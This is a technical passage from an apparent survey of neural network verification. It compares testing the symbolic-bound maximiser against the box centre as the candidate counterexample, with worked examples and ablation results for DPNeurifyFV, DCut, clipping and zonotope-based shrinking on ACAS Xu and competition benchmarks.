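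x ≤ h ≤ 0.5x + 0.5.

The next layer computes p = ReLU(3h + 3) and q = ReLU(2h + 3), which are both always active. The output is p − q, which equals h because the constants cancel. The property requires the output to be at most 0.5, so every x above 0.5 is a counterexample.

The ordinary method takes the upper bound of p, which is 1.5x + 4.5, and subtracts the lower bound of q, which is 2x + 3:

p − q ≤ 1.5 − 0.5x.

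This bound reaches its maximum of 2 at x = −1. The network outputs 0 there, so the candidate is spurious, and it is as far as possible from the counterexamples.

A fresh variable prevents this. The verifier stores the two bounds on h and treats h as another input. In the next layer, p is exactly 3h + 3 and q is exactly 2h + 3, so their difference is h. The verifier substitutes the stored upper bound for h only at this point, which gives 0.5x + 0.5. The maximum of the new bound is 1 instead of 2, and it occurs at x = 1, which is a counterexample.

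An output formula may contain several fresh variables. To get an upper bound in terms of the real inputs, the verifier replaces each fresh variable with its stored upper bound if its coefficient is positive and with its stored lower bound if its coefficient is negative. It can then read off the symbolic maximiser as before.

Paulsen and colleagues introduced fresh variables in 2020 in NeuroDiff, a tool for checking that two networks behave alike. NeuroDiff gave them to the earliest unstable neurons in the network, up to a limit that depended on the number of unstable neurons in each layer. Kern and colleagues found that this can backfire. The formula for a neuron with a fresh variable no longer contains the earlier variables, so terms in those variables can no longer cancel in later layers. If every neuron in a layer is unstable and receives a fresh variable, the formulas in later layers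 contain no input variables until the final substitution. Each fresh variable also makes the formulas longer and slower to compute.

DPNeurifyFV therefore limits the fresh variables in each layer to a fraction λ of the neurons that are not always inactive. It gives them first to the unstable neurons with the widest ranges, where using both lines at once would add the most error. It introduces none in the last hidden layer, because they could not cancel before the output. In the experiments, Kern and colleagues set λ to one half and allowed at most 20 fresh variables in the whole network.

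The DPNeurifyFV paper compares several settings on one ACAS Xu network by computing bounds once over the whole input box of property 1. Without a limit on fresh variables per layer, the first ones tightened the upper bound, but adding many more made it much looser. With smaller values of λ, the bound did not loosen in this way.

### Where to cut the box

ZoPE cuts the widest side of the box, and ReluVal cuts the side with the largest smear value, which also reflects the slope of the output. Kern and colleagues object that neither quantity is a good estimate of how much relaxation error an input causes. Their own score looks at the unstable neurons:

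score of xᵢ = ½ × (width of xᵢ) × (sum of |lᵢⱼ| + |uᵢⱼ| over all unstable neurons j)

Here lᵢⱼ and uᵢⱼ are the coefficients of xᵢ in neuron j's lower and upper formulas. DPNeurifyFV cuts the input with the highest score.

The formula adds up the improvements from a cut. If uᵢⱼ is positive, halving the range of xᵢ lowers neuron j's upper limit in one half of the box by uᵢⱼ times half the original width of that range, and leaves it unchanged in the other. The lower limit improves in the same way. In the two-input example, cutting x₁ at 0 lowers the neuron's upper limit from 1 to 0 in the left half, where the neuron becomes inactive and the property holds. In the right half, the lower limit rises from −3 to −2.

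Because the score gives all unstable neurons equal weight, an input can score highly through neurons that hardly affect the output. The idea comes from *DEEPSPLIT*, in which Henriksen and Lomuscio choose which neuron to split by estimating how the split would tighten the relaxations of later neurons. Kern and colleagues had to adapt it because the original works only with parallel lines. No rule for cutting the box has become standard. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN can cut the longest side or use a "smart branching" score, which is often preferable but does not always help.

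### Bounds kept from the larger box

DPNeurifyFV's method can produce a looser bound for a smaller box than for the box that contains it, which should never happen. The lower line switches abruptly between 0 and L(x), and a cut can trigger the switch.

Consider y = x − ReLU(x), which is never above 0. If x ranges from −1 to 2, the lower line of the ReLU is x, and the upper bound on y is x − x = 0, which is exact. Bisecting the box gives a part in which x ranges from −1 to 0.5. Because the negative side is now longer, the lower line becomes 0, and the upper bound on y loosens to 0.5. The selection of fresh variables can also loosen the bound after a cut, because the verifier may assign them to different neurons than before.

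DPNeurifyFV therefore stores the bounds computed for the larger box, for both hidden neurons and outputs, and replaces them only with tighter ones. This stops the numerical bounds from getting looser, but it may not improve the candidate counterexample. If only the numerical bounds carry over, the input that maximises the symbolic bound must still come from the new formula, even when that formula is looser than the old one.

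### Properties with several output constraints

The rule is simple for a property with one inequality, such as ACAS Xu property 1, because the output layer then has one violation value with one symbolic upper bound.

If a property requires several inequalities to hold at once, an input that breaks any one of them is a counterexample. Kern and colleagues maximise the largest violation among the inequalities, each of which has its own symbolic bound and its own maximiser.

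Properties 2, 3 and 4 are harder because several inequalities together define the outputs they forbid. For property 2, the violation value is the smallest of the four leads that "clear of conflict" has over the other scores. Kern and colleagues handle such a property by minimising how far the output is from satisfying all the inequalities, which means maximising the smallest lead under the sign convention used here.

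Maximising each lead separately can miss a violation. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and a violation requires both leads, 0.5 + x and 0.5 − x, to be above 0. The first is largest at x = 1 and the second at x = −1, but at each of these points the other lead is −0.5, so neither point is a counterexample. Every x strictly between −0.5 and 0.5 is a counterexample, including the centre, x = 0. A linear program that maximises the smaller of the two leads finds x = 0.

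Kern and colleagues explain the rule for a single symbolic bound, but not how DPNeurifyFV chooses one input for a forbidden set. ZoPE, whose code they extended, sometimes solves a linear program for such properties, and the solution would be a natural input to test. This matters for the experiment below because property 1 has no violated instances and most of the violations come from property 2.

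### Replacing the maximiser with the centre

The paper includes an ablation study, in which the researchers remove or replace one component at a time and measure the effect. The study directly compares the symbolic maximiser with the centre of the input box inside the same verifier, which the experiments with ReluVal, Neurify, VeriNet and ZoPE did not do.

Kern and colleagues ran each version on the same 180 ACAS Xu instances they used to time ZoPE and nnenum, again with a single thread and a 60-second limit. They used a desktop with an Intel i7-2600 processor. The times below are totals for the solved instances.

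| Version | Violated instances solved | Total time (seconds) | Safe instances solved | Total time (seconds) | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DPNeurifyFV | 45 | 12.82 | 133 | 39.91 | 2 |
| Centre instead of symbolic maximiser | 45 | 25.78 | 133 | 40.48 | 2 |
| NeuroDiff's rule for fresh variables | 45 | 20.40 | 133 | 56.02 | 2 |
| Without the new splitting score | 45 | 100.17 | 132 | 245.58 | 3 |
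| Without fresh variables | 45 | 137.33 | 124 | 1,253.53 | 11 |
| ZoPE | 44 | 81.51 | 132 | 124.39 | 4 |

Testing the symbolic maximiser instead of the centre halved the average time on violated instances, from 0.57 seconds to 0.28. The time on safe instances fell by only 1.4%. Over all solved instances, the change cut the running time by about a fifth.

The safe instances are a rough check on the measurement. No tested input can end the search on a safe instance, and DPNeurifyFV's splitting score does not depend on the tested input, so both versions should bound the same boxes and take about the same time. Their total times differ by 0.57 seconds on the safe instances and 12.96 seconds on the violated ones, so random timing variation is unlikely to explain the halving.

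Both versions found 45 violations, and there were probably no others to find. At the 2026 competition, the best tools found 47 violations on the whole ACAS Xu benchmark, which also includes properties 5 to 10. Properties 7 and 8 account for two of them, leaving 45 for the properties in this experiment. If so, the two undecided instances are safe, and no choice of candidate could have settled them. The experiment could show that the maximiser finds violations sooner, but not whether it finds violations that the centre rule would miss within the time limit.

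The totals also don't show how the saving is distributed across instances. With a limit of 60 seconds per instance, one or two hard instances could account for most of the 13 seconds. The maximiser might have saved a little time on nearly every network, or a lot on a few while slowing others. Kern and colleagues give no breakdown by instance for the two versions and no results from repeated runs.

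### The larger effect of better bounds and splitting

Fresh variables and the splitting score made a much bigger difference. Without fresh variables, DPNeurifyFV took almost 11 times as long on violated instances and solved nine fewer safe ones. Without the splitting score, it took about eight times as long on violated instances and six times as long on safe ones.

Both of these weaker versions still tested the symbolic maximiser, but on the violated instances they took roughly four to five times as long as the version that tested centres and kept both improvements. Testing the maximiser did not make up for looser bounds or worse choices of where to cut. Loose bounds can lead the verifier to test the wrong corner, as in the example with p and q, and they also make it examine more boxes before it reaches one with an easy counterexample.

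On violated instances, DPNeurifyFV had most of its advantage over ZoPE even when it tested centres, taking 25.78 seconds in total compared with 81.51 for ZoPE. Testing the input that maximises the symbolic bound instead saved another 13 seconds. Better bounds also help when testing centres, because the search discards safe parts of the box earlier and spends more of its time where the counterexamples are.

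Kern and colleagues did not test the centre in the version without fresh variables, so the study does not show how the benefit of testing the maximiser depends on the tightness of the bounds. With loose bounds, the maximiser might help less, because it would more often be a spurious counterexample. It might instead save more time, because each box the search skips would otherwise lead to many further splits.

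The result does not contradict Strong and colleagues' finding that better candidates brought ZoPE little benefit, because their argument was about optimisation. But the evidence for the maximiser comes from one benchmark, whose networks have only five inputs, and even the centre rule found every known violation there in about half a second on average. On an image classifier, which has far more inputs, splitting the box along its sides would hardly shrink it, and the first few candidates would matter far more.

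### Later uses of the rule

The same rule works in some verifiers that split neurons, such as MN-BaB. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, use it in DRG-BaB, which is built on α,β-CROWN. Like Kern and colleagues, they point out that the bound computation already supplies the coefficients. They add that a GPU can construct the corners for many subproblems at once, whereas a linear solver usually runs on the CPU and would delay the search. They weigh the rule against linear programming and gradient attacks, but do not consider the centre.

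Kern later returned to solver-based candidates in VeryDiff (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Differential Verification*), which checks whether a pruned network still behaves like the original. One property it can check is that both networks choose the same class for every input. For each pair of classes, VeryDiff looks for an input that the original network could assign to one class and the pruned network to the other. The condition on the original network ties the input values together, so setting each value separately no longer gives the maximum. VeryDiff therefore solves a linear program and, if its maximum is positive, checks whether the solution is a real counterexample.

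VeryDiff's results on another property, which limits the numerical difference between the two networks' outputs, show that a verifier can prove more instances than a competitor yet find fewer counterexamples. On pruned ACAS Xu networks, VeryDiff found 153 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN 150. On pruned MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved twice as many instances as α,β-CROWN (352 to 175) but found fewer counterexamples (62 to 110). Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN's gradient attacks explain its lead in counterexamples. The comparison does not test the linear program's candidates, because VeryDiff checks this property from its bounds, without a solver.

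DCut, Hjort and Rezine's 2026 verifier, still tests the centre of the current input bounds. It cuts the input space along slanted planes so that a chosen neuron stops being unstable. DCut uses Neurify's sloped lines and, like DPNeurifyFV, keeps neuron bounds from earlier rounds, so it has the symbolic bounds it would need to choose a corner instead. Hjort and Rezine note that several ways of picking the point would work and describe the centre as simple and efficient.

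## When the symbolic maximiser finds a violation and when the centre does better

DPNeurifyFV's rule relies on the symbolic bound approximating the network well. Kern and colleagues do not work out how close the approximation has to be, although this takes only a little algebra.

### How tight the bound has to be

Let ub(x) be the symbolic upper bound on the violation value, x̂ the symbolic maximiser, and gap(x) = ub(x) − v(x) the relaxation gap. By definition,

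v(x̂) = ub(x̂) − gap(x̂).

No input in the box has a higher bound than x̂, so ub(x̂) is at least the bound at the truly worst input, which in turn is at least v\*. Therefore

v(x̂) ≥ v\* − gap(x̂).

The symbolic maximiser is therefore a counterexample whenever v\* is greater than the gap at that point, however loose the bound is elsewhere in the box.

In the two-input example, v\* was 0.5 and the gap at (1, 1) was zero, so the test had to succeed. In the previous section's example with p and q, v\* was also 0.5, but the ordinary bound was too high by 2 at its maximiser, x = −1. The guarantee did not apply, and the candidate was spurious.

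A verifier can't use the inequality to predict success, because it knows neither v\* nor the gap before it runs the network. What the inequality does show is which kind of looseness matters, especially if we keep the gap at the worst input x\* instead of dropping it:

v\* − v(x̂) ≤ gap(x̂) − gap(x\*)

If the bound is too high by the same amount everywhere, the right-hand side is 0 and the maximiser is exactly the worst input, even if the bound is too high to prove the property. To give a good candidate, the bound has to rise and fall where the network's output does.

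Splitting the box makes the guarantee easier to satisfy. A neuron's relaxation error cannot exceed the width of its input range, and these ranges shrink with the box. If the search keeps splitting the box around an input with a positive violation value, the gap eventually drops below that value and the maximiser finds a violation.

### The centre of a linear region

When no neuron in a box is unstable, the network is linear there, apart from a constant. Suppose the property has a single output constraint, so that v is linear too. Let c be the centre, gᵢ the slope of v in input i, and rᵢ half the width of the box along that input. Then

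v(x) = v(c) + the sum of gᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ).

Each term can add at most |gᵢ|rᵢ, and all of them can do so at the same corner, so

v\* = v(c) + the sum of |gᵢ|rᵢ.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) proves this formula as a lemma and uses it for concretisation. The formula also gives the error of the centre rule, which the paper does not discuss. The value of v at the centre is lower than v\* by the sum of |gᵢ|rᵢ, which is half the difference between the highest and lowest values of v in the box. The centre therefore misses every violation for which v\* is no larger than that sum, while the symbolic maximiser misses none because the bound is exact.

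In the two-input example, this explains why the centre of [0.5, 1] × [0.5, 1] just fails to be a counterexample. Both slopes are 1 and both half-widths are 0.25, so the shortfall is 0.5, which equals v\*. One more bisection reduces the shortfall to 0.375, and the new centre is a counterexample.

The formula also shows that ReluVal's splitting rule suits its choice of the centre as candidate. In a linear region, the input with the largest smear value contributes most to the centre's shortfall, so splitting on that input, as ReluVal does, reduces the shortfall most.

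With many inputs, even the best bisection helps very little. If all inputs contribute equally, one bisection removes a tenth of the shortfall for a network with five inputs, but only 1/1,568 of it for an MNIST image with 784 pixels.

In a box with unstable neurons, either point can have the higher violation value. Let S be the amount by which the symbolic bound falls between its maximiser and the centre, which is the sum of |uᵢ|rᵢ, where uᵢ is the bound's coefficient for input i. Subtracting the gaps from the bounds at the two points gives

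v(x̂) − v(c) = S − (gap(x̂) − gap(c)).

The centre does better exactly when the gap at the maximiser exceeds the gap at the centre by more than S. This can happen when the bound is nearly flat, or when it is much too high at one corner.

### A peak inside the box

A small network with one input shows the centre doing better. It computes

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1.2, and the property is f ≤ 0.5. The function equals 1 − |x|, so it peaks at x = 0, and the counterexamples are the inputs strictly between −0.5 and 0.5.

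Both neurons are unstable. Bounding f from above requires a lower line for each, and DPNeurifyFV uses the line that encloses less area. The first neuron's input runs from −1 to 1.2, so its positive side is longer and the lower line is x. The second neuron's input runs from −1.2 to 1, so its lower line is 0. This gives the bound f(x) ≤ 1 − x. The bound is largest at x = −1, where f itself is 0.

The centre, x = 0.1, is a counterexample with f = 0.9. The bound falls by 1.1 from x = −1 to the centre, but it exceeds f by 2 at x = −1 and equals f at the centre, so the formula above correctly gives the centre as the better candidate.

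Bisecting the box at 0.1 corrects the mistake:

| Box | Upper bound on f | Symbolic maximiser | f there | Centre | f there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1.2] | 1 − x | −1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| [−1, 0.1] | 1 + x | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.45 | 0.55 |
| [0.1, 1.2] | 1 − x | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

In both halves the maximiser is now 0.1, which is a counterexample. The wrong candidate has cost the verifier one bisection.

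Tighter bounds alone would not solve this problem, because a rule that tests only corners misses any violation confined to the interior. α,β-CROWN can adjust the slope of each neuron's lower line between 0 and 1. If it gives both neurons the same slope, the terms in x cancel and the bound becomes f ≤ 1. No upper bound can be lower, because f(0) = 1. But this bound is constant, so it cannot guide the choice of input, and f satisfies the property at both ends of the box.

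In one dimension, the first cut turns the old centre into a corner. With more inputs, a corner takes more cuts to reach the old centre, because each cut moves it along only one side. Suppose a network computes 1 minus the average of |xᵢ|, with every input between −1 and 1 and the same limit of 0.5. The centre violates the property before any cuts, but a corner violates it only after the verifier has cut more than half of the sides, which takes three cuts for five inputs and 393 for 784.

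When the violation lies at a corner of the original box, the symbolic maximiser has the advantage, as in the two-input example. Nobody has measured which case is more common in trained networks. DPNeurifyFV's results on ACAS Xu suggest that corners were usually the better choice there, but Kern and colleagues do not report where in the boxes the counterexamples lay.

### Inputs with a coefficient of zero

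If an input's coefficient in the symbolic bound is 0, every value of that input gives the same bound and the guarantee holds for all of them, but the verifier still has to pick one. In DRG-BaB, Li and colleagues set such an input to its lower limit. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) start from the centre and move each input by its half-width times the sign of its coefficient. They wrote their tool in MATLAB, where the sign of 0 is 0, so an input with a zero coefficient stays at its central value.

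These conventions can decide whether the test succeeds. With the constant bound f ≤ 1 in the one-input example, the lower limit gives x = −1, which is spurious, while the sign formula gives x = 0.1, a counterexample. When the bound is constant, the sign formula returns the centre of the box. ReluVal often has such bounds, and on those boxes its centre rule tests the same point as the symbolic maximiser with ties broken in favour of the centre.

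There is a modest argument for choosing the centre when an input's coefficient is 0 and its two limits tie. The best value of the input is at most one half-width from the centre but can be a full width from a limit. If the violation value changes by at most L per unit of that input, the largest possible loss in violation value from choosing the centre is therefore half that from choosing the wrong limit. A limit could still be better if the coefficient is 0 only because a relaxation removed a neuron that matters, but the bound gives no way to tell which limit.

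Coefficients close to 0 are more awkward, because the rule uses only their signs. With Neurify's parallel lines, the bound in the one-input example is about 1 − 0.09x. It changes by only 0.2 across the box, but the verifier still tests x = −1. An optimiser that adjusts the slopes may also leave a small coefficient instead of cancelling it exactly, and the sign of that coefficient then determines which end of the box the verifier tests.

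### Testing both points

A verifier can test both points instead of choosing between them. On an ACAS Xu network, running the network a second time adds at most about 8% to the work on each box, because computing the bounds takes much more work than running the network. In DPNeurifyFV, the tested points do not affect which boxes the search examines next, so testing both would find a counterexample after no more boxes than either rule alone. Kern and colleagues compared the two points only as alternatives.

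The extra run can't help on a safe instance, and on a violated one it helps only if the added point succeeds first. When a verifier splits neurons to check an image classifier, the extra run would usually be useless after the first test, because the centre remains the original image in every subproblem.

Corners also need more careful rounding, because they lie exactly on the input limits and the check described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* allows no tolerance there. A program that computes a corner as the centre plus the half-width may exceed the limit in the last digit. Converting the input to a shorter number format can also push it over the limit, since the nearest 32-bit number to 0.1 is slightly above 0.1. Copying the limits and rounding them inwards avoids both errors. Rounding does not push the centre outside a box of ordinary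 width.

### Regions cut by slanted planes

This assumes the region is a box, but the slanted cuts in Hjort and Rezine's DCut produce regions of other shapes. DCut picks an unstable neuron and uses its two symbolic formulas to create up to three subproblems. The neuron is active wherever its lower formula is at least 0, and inactive wherever its upper formula is at most 0. Any inputs between these two regions form the third subproblem.

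For each subproblem, DCut rotates the coordinates so that one new axis is perpendicular to the cut. It uses a linear solver to find the region's limits along the new axes and encloses the region in a rotated box. It can then compute symbolic bounds on this box as usual.

Hjort and Rezine illustrate this with the max(x, y) network from the previous section. Its unstable neuron has the input y − x, so the cut runs along the diagonal. In the half where y is larger, the new coordinates are

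x′ = (y − x)/√2, between 0 and √2/2, and y′ = (x + y)/√2, between 0 and √2.

In the rotated coordinates, the output is (x′ + y′)/√2. Its maximum on the rotated box is 1.5, at the corner where both coordinates are largest. In the original coordinates, that corner is x = 0.5 and y = 1.5, which is outside the input box. A verifier that took its candidate from the rotated box would therefore test an input that cannot be a counterexample.

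DCut obtains a tighter bound by returning to the original coordinates while still treating the neuron as active. The upper bound is then y, whose maximum of 1 proves the property. Because x has a coefficient of 0, every point with y = 1 maximises the bound.

The centre that DCut tests is also ambiguous. The half with y above x is a triangle that still touches all four sides of the square, so its limits in x and y are the same as the square's. The midpoint of those limits is (0.5, 0.5), which the verifier has already tested. The midpoint in the rotated coordinates is (0.25, 0.75), which lies inside the triangle. It is unclear from Hjort and Rezine's description which midpoint DCut uses.

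Across the ACAS Xu instances, DCut examined fewer subproblems than ReluVal in about 94% of cases but was faster in only 12%. Hjort and Rezine attribute the slower runs to the linear solver. On one instance of property 1, DCut proved the property with 17,532 subproblems, while ReluVal needed 621,592. Both tools test centres, so the comparison does not show which choice of candidate is better.

Zhou and colleagues also use slanted planes, but they return to an ordinary box each time. Their relaxed clipping shrinks the box to the smallest one that covers the part where the symbolic bound has not yet proved the property. In the one-input example, the bound 1 − x proves the property for x ≥ 0.5, so the box shrinks from [−1, 1.2] to [−1, 0.5]. On ACAS Xu, the method reduced α,β-CROWN's subproblems by 56% and the total time on proved instances from 281 seconds to 151.

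Clipping never removes the symbolic maximiser, because the bound is positive there. Whenever clipping tightens an input's limit, the centre moves closer to the maximiser. In a linear region, the clipped box extends at most v\*/|gᵢ| from the maximiser along input i, so each input adds at most v\*/2 to the centre's shortfall from the maximiser's violation value. With one input, the centre is therefore always a counterexample. With five inputs, the shortfall can reach 2.5v\*, giving the centre a violation value of −1.5v\*. The counterexamples then fill only 1/120 of the clipped box, in the corner at the maximiser.

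If a single plane cuts the box, a verifier can also find the exact maximiser of the bound on the remaining region without a general solver. Zhou and colleagues show that this is the continuous knapsack problem, which is solved by filling a bag with divisible goods in order of value per unit of weight. Most of the computation is sorting the inputs. They use the method to tighten bounds, but it also produces an input to test.

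One example is the bound x₁ + 2x₂ from the Neurify section, with both inputs between −1 and 1 and the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The unconstrained maximiser, (1, 1), exceeds the constraint's limit by 1. Lowering x₁ by 1 reduces the bound by 1, while lowering x₂ by 1 reduces it by 2. Lowering x₁ therefore keeps the bound higher and gives (0, 1), the solver's answer. At most one input needs to end up strictly between its limits.

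A verifier that splits neurons may need to test points other than the corners of the input box. In the one-input example, splitting does not change the box [−1, 1.2], and neither end is a counterexample. A verifier that tests only the corners of the original box would never find the violation, even after splitting both neurons. The knapsack method would find it, because in the part where x ≥ 0, the exact bound 1 − x is largest at x = 0, where f reaches its maximum of 1.

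With several planes, the sorting method no longer gives the exact answer in one pass. Zhou and colleagues instead adjust the weight of one constraint at a time, which produces a valid bound but not necessarily the input that attains the true maximum. In their tests, one round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when stopped after ten iterations. The average errors in the bounds were similar, at 0.00085 and 0.0007 respectively.

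## Set-based verification with zonotopes (2025): reading candidates from the output set

Koller and colleagues posted their verification method in May 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Its central step, much like Zhou and colleagues' relaxed clipping, shrinks a box to the part where a violation is still possible. The verifier is part of CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich that came sixth in the 2026 competition. Like ZoPE, it encloses the network's outputs in a zonotope, but it tests a corner of the input box instead of the centre.

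### Coefficients shared by inputs and outputs

The zonotopes have the same form as ZoPE's, c + Gβ. The first entries of β give each input's position between its limits, from −1 at the lower limit to 1 at the upper, and the others represent the approximation errors of unstable neurons. The network's layers change c and G but not the inputs' entries in β, so the input and output sets share those entries. Koller and colleagues picture the possible values of β as a high-dimensional cube and the two sets as its shadows. Each point in the cube gives a point in both sets, so an unsafe point in the output set has a corresponding input to test.

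Before the idea was used on neural networks, Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff (2019) applied it to systems described by differential equations in *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets*. They used it to find the starting states from which a system could reach a forbidden state. They show that some ways of describing a set lose the link between a starting state and the state it leads to. For example, if the numbers from −1 to 3 are described only by the two ends of the range, the number 2 lies three quarters of the way along. The function 2x² turns this range into 0 to 18, and three quarters of the way along that is 13.5, but the function's value at 2 is 8. Zonotopes keep the link through every operation they examined.

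### From the worst output to an input

The example in Koller and colleagues' paper has two inputs, x₁ = β₁/√2 and x₂ = β₂/√2, so each lies between about −0.71 and 0.71. The network computes

y₁ = ReLU(1 + (x₁ − x₂)/√2) and y₂ = ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2).

The neuron for y₁ is never inactive in this box, while the one for y₂ is unstable. The output zonotope is

y₁ = 1 + 0.5β₁ − 0.5β₂

y₂ = 0.25 + 0.25β₁ + 0.25β₂ + 0.25β₃,

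where β₃ stands for the approximation error. An output is unsafe if y₁ is at least 1.5.

Let a be the direction in which outputs become less safe, here (1, 0). The value of a·(c + Gβ) is largest when each βᵢ equals the sign of (Gᵀa)ᵢ. In the example, Gᵀa is (0.5, −0.5, 0), so β₁ = 1, β₂ = −1, and y₁ reaches 2. The same β₁ and β₂ give the candidate input (0.71, −0.71). The real network's output for this input is (2, 0), so it is a counterexample.

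The formula printed in the paper gives the opposite corner. Koller and colleagues describe the unsafe outputs by inequalities Ay ≤ b, so y₁ ≥ 1.5 becomes −y₁ ≤ −1.5, and they set β to the sign of AG. That gives β₁ = −1 and β₂ = 1, where y₁ is 0, the safest value in the set. The formula needs a minus sign, but their test for whether a box is safe uses the correct extreme. Their program presumably takes the candidate from the correct corner too, since it finds most of the known violations.

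If several inequalities together define the unsafe set, the method produces one candidate for each inequality. A candidate may not satisfy the other inequalities, as in the example with two leads in the DPNeurifyFV section.

### Coefficients that belong only to errors

To find the worst output, the verifier sets all the entries of β, including those for approximation errors. The error entries don't correspond to anything in the input, so the verifier drops them when it computes the candidate. The resulting candidate is the symbolic maximiser for the zonotope's upper bound. The network's real output at the candidate lies in the range that the error entries span, and may be far from the worst output.

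The one-input example from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1.2 and the property f ≤ 0.5, shows how much this can matter. Its output zonotope is approximately

0.445 − 0.1β₁ + 0.273β₂ + 0.273β₃,

where β₁ is the position of x, and β₂ and β₃ are the errors of the two neurons. The maximum is about 1.09, and the errors account for 0.55 of the 0.65 by which it exceeds the central value. The candidate depends only on the sign of the small coefficient −0.1, which selects x = −1. With β₁ fixed at −1, the zonotope allows any output from 0 to 1.09, and the real one is 0.

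These ranges also show when a candidate is certain to succeed. If the output is still unsafe with every error entry at the value most favourable to safety, the network must violate the property there. In the paper's example, y₁ has no error term, so the verifier could have predicted the violation. But running the network is a more precise test and takes little time. The time to check a candidate grows with the square of the number of columns in G, while the time to enclose the outputs grows with the cube.

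### Shrinking the box

The shared coefficients also show which inputs could still be unsafe. In the paper's example, the unsafe condition y₁ ≥ 1.5 becomes 1 + 0.5β₁ − 0.5β₂ ≥ 1.5, or β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1, so the verifier can discard every input that fails it. If an output has error terms, the verifier uses their worst-case values, so it never removes a counterexample.

The remaining inputs form a triangle, which the verifier encloses in a new box. Since −β₂ is at most 1, β₁ must be at least 0, and likewise β₂ must be at most 0. The new box is a quarter the size of the old one, so the share of violating inputs in the box rises from one eighth to one half.

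With several constraints, this calculation can leave the box larger than necessary because it treats the constraints one at a time. Finding the exact limits takes two linear programs per dimension. Koller and colleagues compared the two methods on the 45 instances of ACAS Xu property 1. Exact limits took 823 seconds per instance on average and the quick calculation took 1.0 second, but the number of subproblems was almost the same (277.0 and 277.6).

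The full loop runs as follows:

1. Take a box from the queue and enclose its outputs in a zonotope.
2. Discard the box if the zonotope cannot contain an unsafe output.
3. Otherwise compute a candidate for each inequality and run the network on it. Stop if one is a counterexample.
4. Split the box, either at the middle of one input's range or where an unstable neuron switches state.
5. Shrink each part and put it in the queue.

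Koller and colleagues apply eight rounds of shrinking after each split, because a smaller box usually has tighter bounds, which can exclude further inputs. They also tried passing the output condition back through the network one layer at a time, so that only errors from later layers weaken the condition at each layer. On ACAS Xu property 3, the number of subproblems averaged 24,786 without shrinking, 1,983 when the condition went straight from the outputs to the inputs, and 1,024 when it went layer by layer.

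### How discarding safe inputs helps the search

The one-input example needs a split, because its first candidate is spurious and the bound is too flat to exclude anything. After a cut at 0.1, shrinking has the following effect:

| Part | After shrinking | Old centre | f there | New centre | f there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0.1] | [−0.61, 0.1] | −0.45 | 0.55 | −0.26 | 0.74 |
| [0.1, 1.2] | [0.1, 0.5] | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

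In the right-hand part, the old centre satisfies the property and the new one violates it, so a verifier that tested centres would benefit directly from shrinking. A verifier that tests the symbolic maximiser benefits less directly, because shrinking never removes the maximiser from the box. In this example the maximiser is x = 0.1 in both parts, with or without shrinking. A later candidate improves only if the verifier computes new bounds on the smaller box. The neurons then have narrower ranges, the error terms shrink, and the signs of the input coefficients are more likely to match the network's behaviour. The verifier also spends less time on regions that cannot contain a violation.

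### Results on the 2024 competition benchmarks

Koller and colleagues ran their tool with and without shrinking on benchmarks from the 2024 competition. The table lists the tool's results beside α,β-CROWN's results from the competition. Each cell gives the number of violated instances found, then the number of safe instances proved.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Without shrinking | With shrinking | α,β-CROWN |
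|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 / 138 | 47 / 138 | 47 / 139 |
| Collins RUL (maintenance prediction) | 400–800 | 32 / 30 | 32 / 30 | 32 / 30 |
| CORA (images) | 784 or 3,072 | 54 / 18 | 128 / 18 | 134 / 24 |
| Dist Shift (distorted digits) | 792 | 8 / 63 | 8 / 63 | 8 / 63 |
| MetaRoom (camera movement) | 5,376 | 3 / 90 | 7 / 90 | 7 / 91 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 30 | 575 / 298 | 652 / 311 | 659 / 421 |
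| TLLVerifyBench (synthetic networks) | 2 | 17 / 15 | 17 / 15 | 17 / 15 |
| Total | | 736 / 652 | 891 / 665 | 904 / 783 |

With shrinking, the tool found 155 more violations but proved only 13 more instances safe. It found almost as many violations as α,β-CROWN, although it proved 15% fewer instances safe. The tool ran on a laptop, whereas the competition used servers with three times as much graphics memory.

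Almost all the extra violations came from CORA and safeNLP. The CORA networks have seven hidden layers, so approximation errors build up over more layers and the first candidate is probably spurious more often. But other methods can find these violations without much difficulty. In 2026, SuperSimple's gradient attack did almost as well on CORA as the best tool. On CORA, then, shrinking mostly made up for weak early candidates that a gradient search could also have repaired.

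Whether shrinking saves time depends on the number of inputs. On instances that both versions solved, it cut the average time from 4.9 to 0.1 seconds on CORA and from 7.6 to 1.1 seconds on MetaRoom. On ACAS Xu, it reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652, but the average time rose from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds because plain input splitting is already fast with five inputs. On TLLVerifyBench, where shrinking removed few subproblems, the time nearly doubled.

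### Replacing the candidate rule

In an earlier version of the paper, Koller and colleagues tested their candidate rule on safeNLP by replacing their candidate with the centre of the output zonotope, which corresponds to the centre of the input box, and with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM is an attack that takes one step in the direction given by the signs of the gradient.

| Input tested | Violated instances found | Share of α,β-CROWN's 659 |
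|---|---|---|
| Centre | 176 | 27% |
| FGSM | 274 | 42% |
| Corner from the output zonotope | 621 | 94% |

This is much stronger evidence against using the centre than DPNeurifyFV's comparison on ACAS Xu, where the two rules differed only in speed. The safeNLP networks have 30 inputs, so by the previous section's estimate, one bisection removes only about a sixtieth of the centre's shortfall. With a limit of 20 seconds per instance, many searches would run out of time before reaching a box whose centre is a counterexample.

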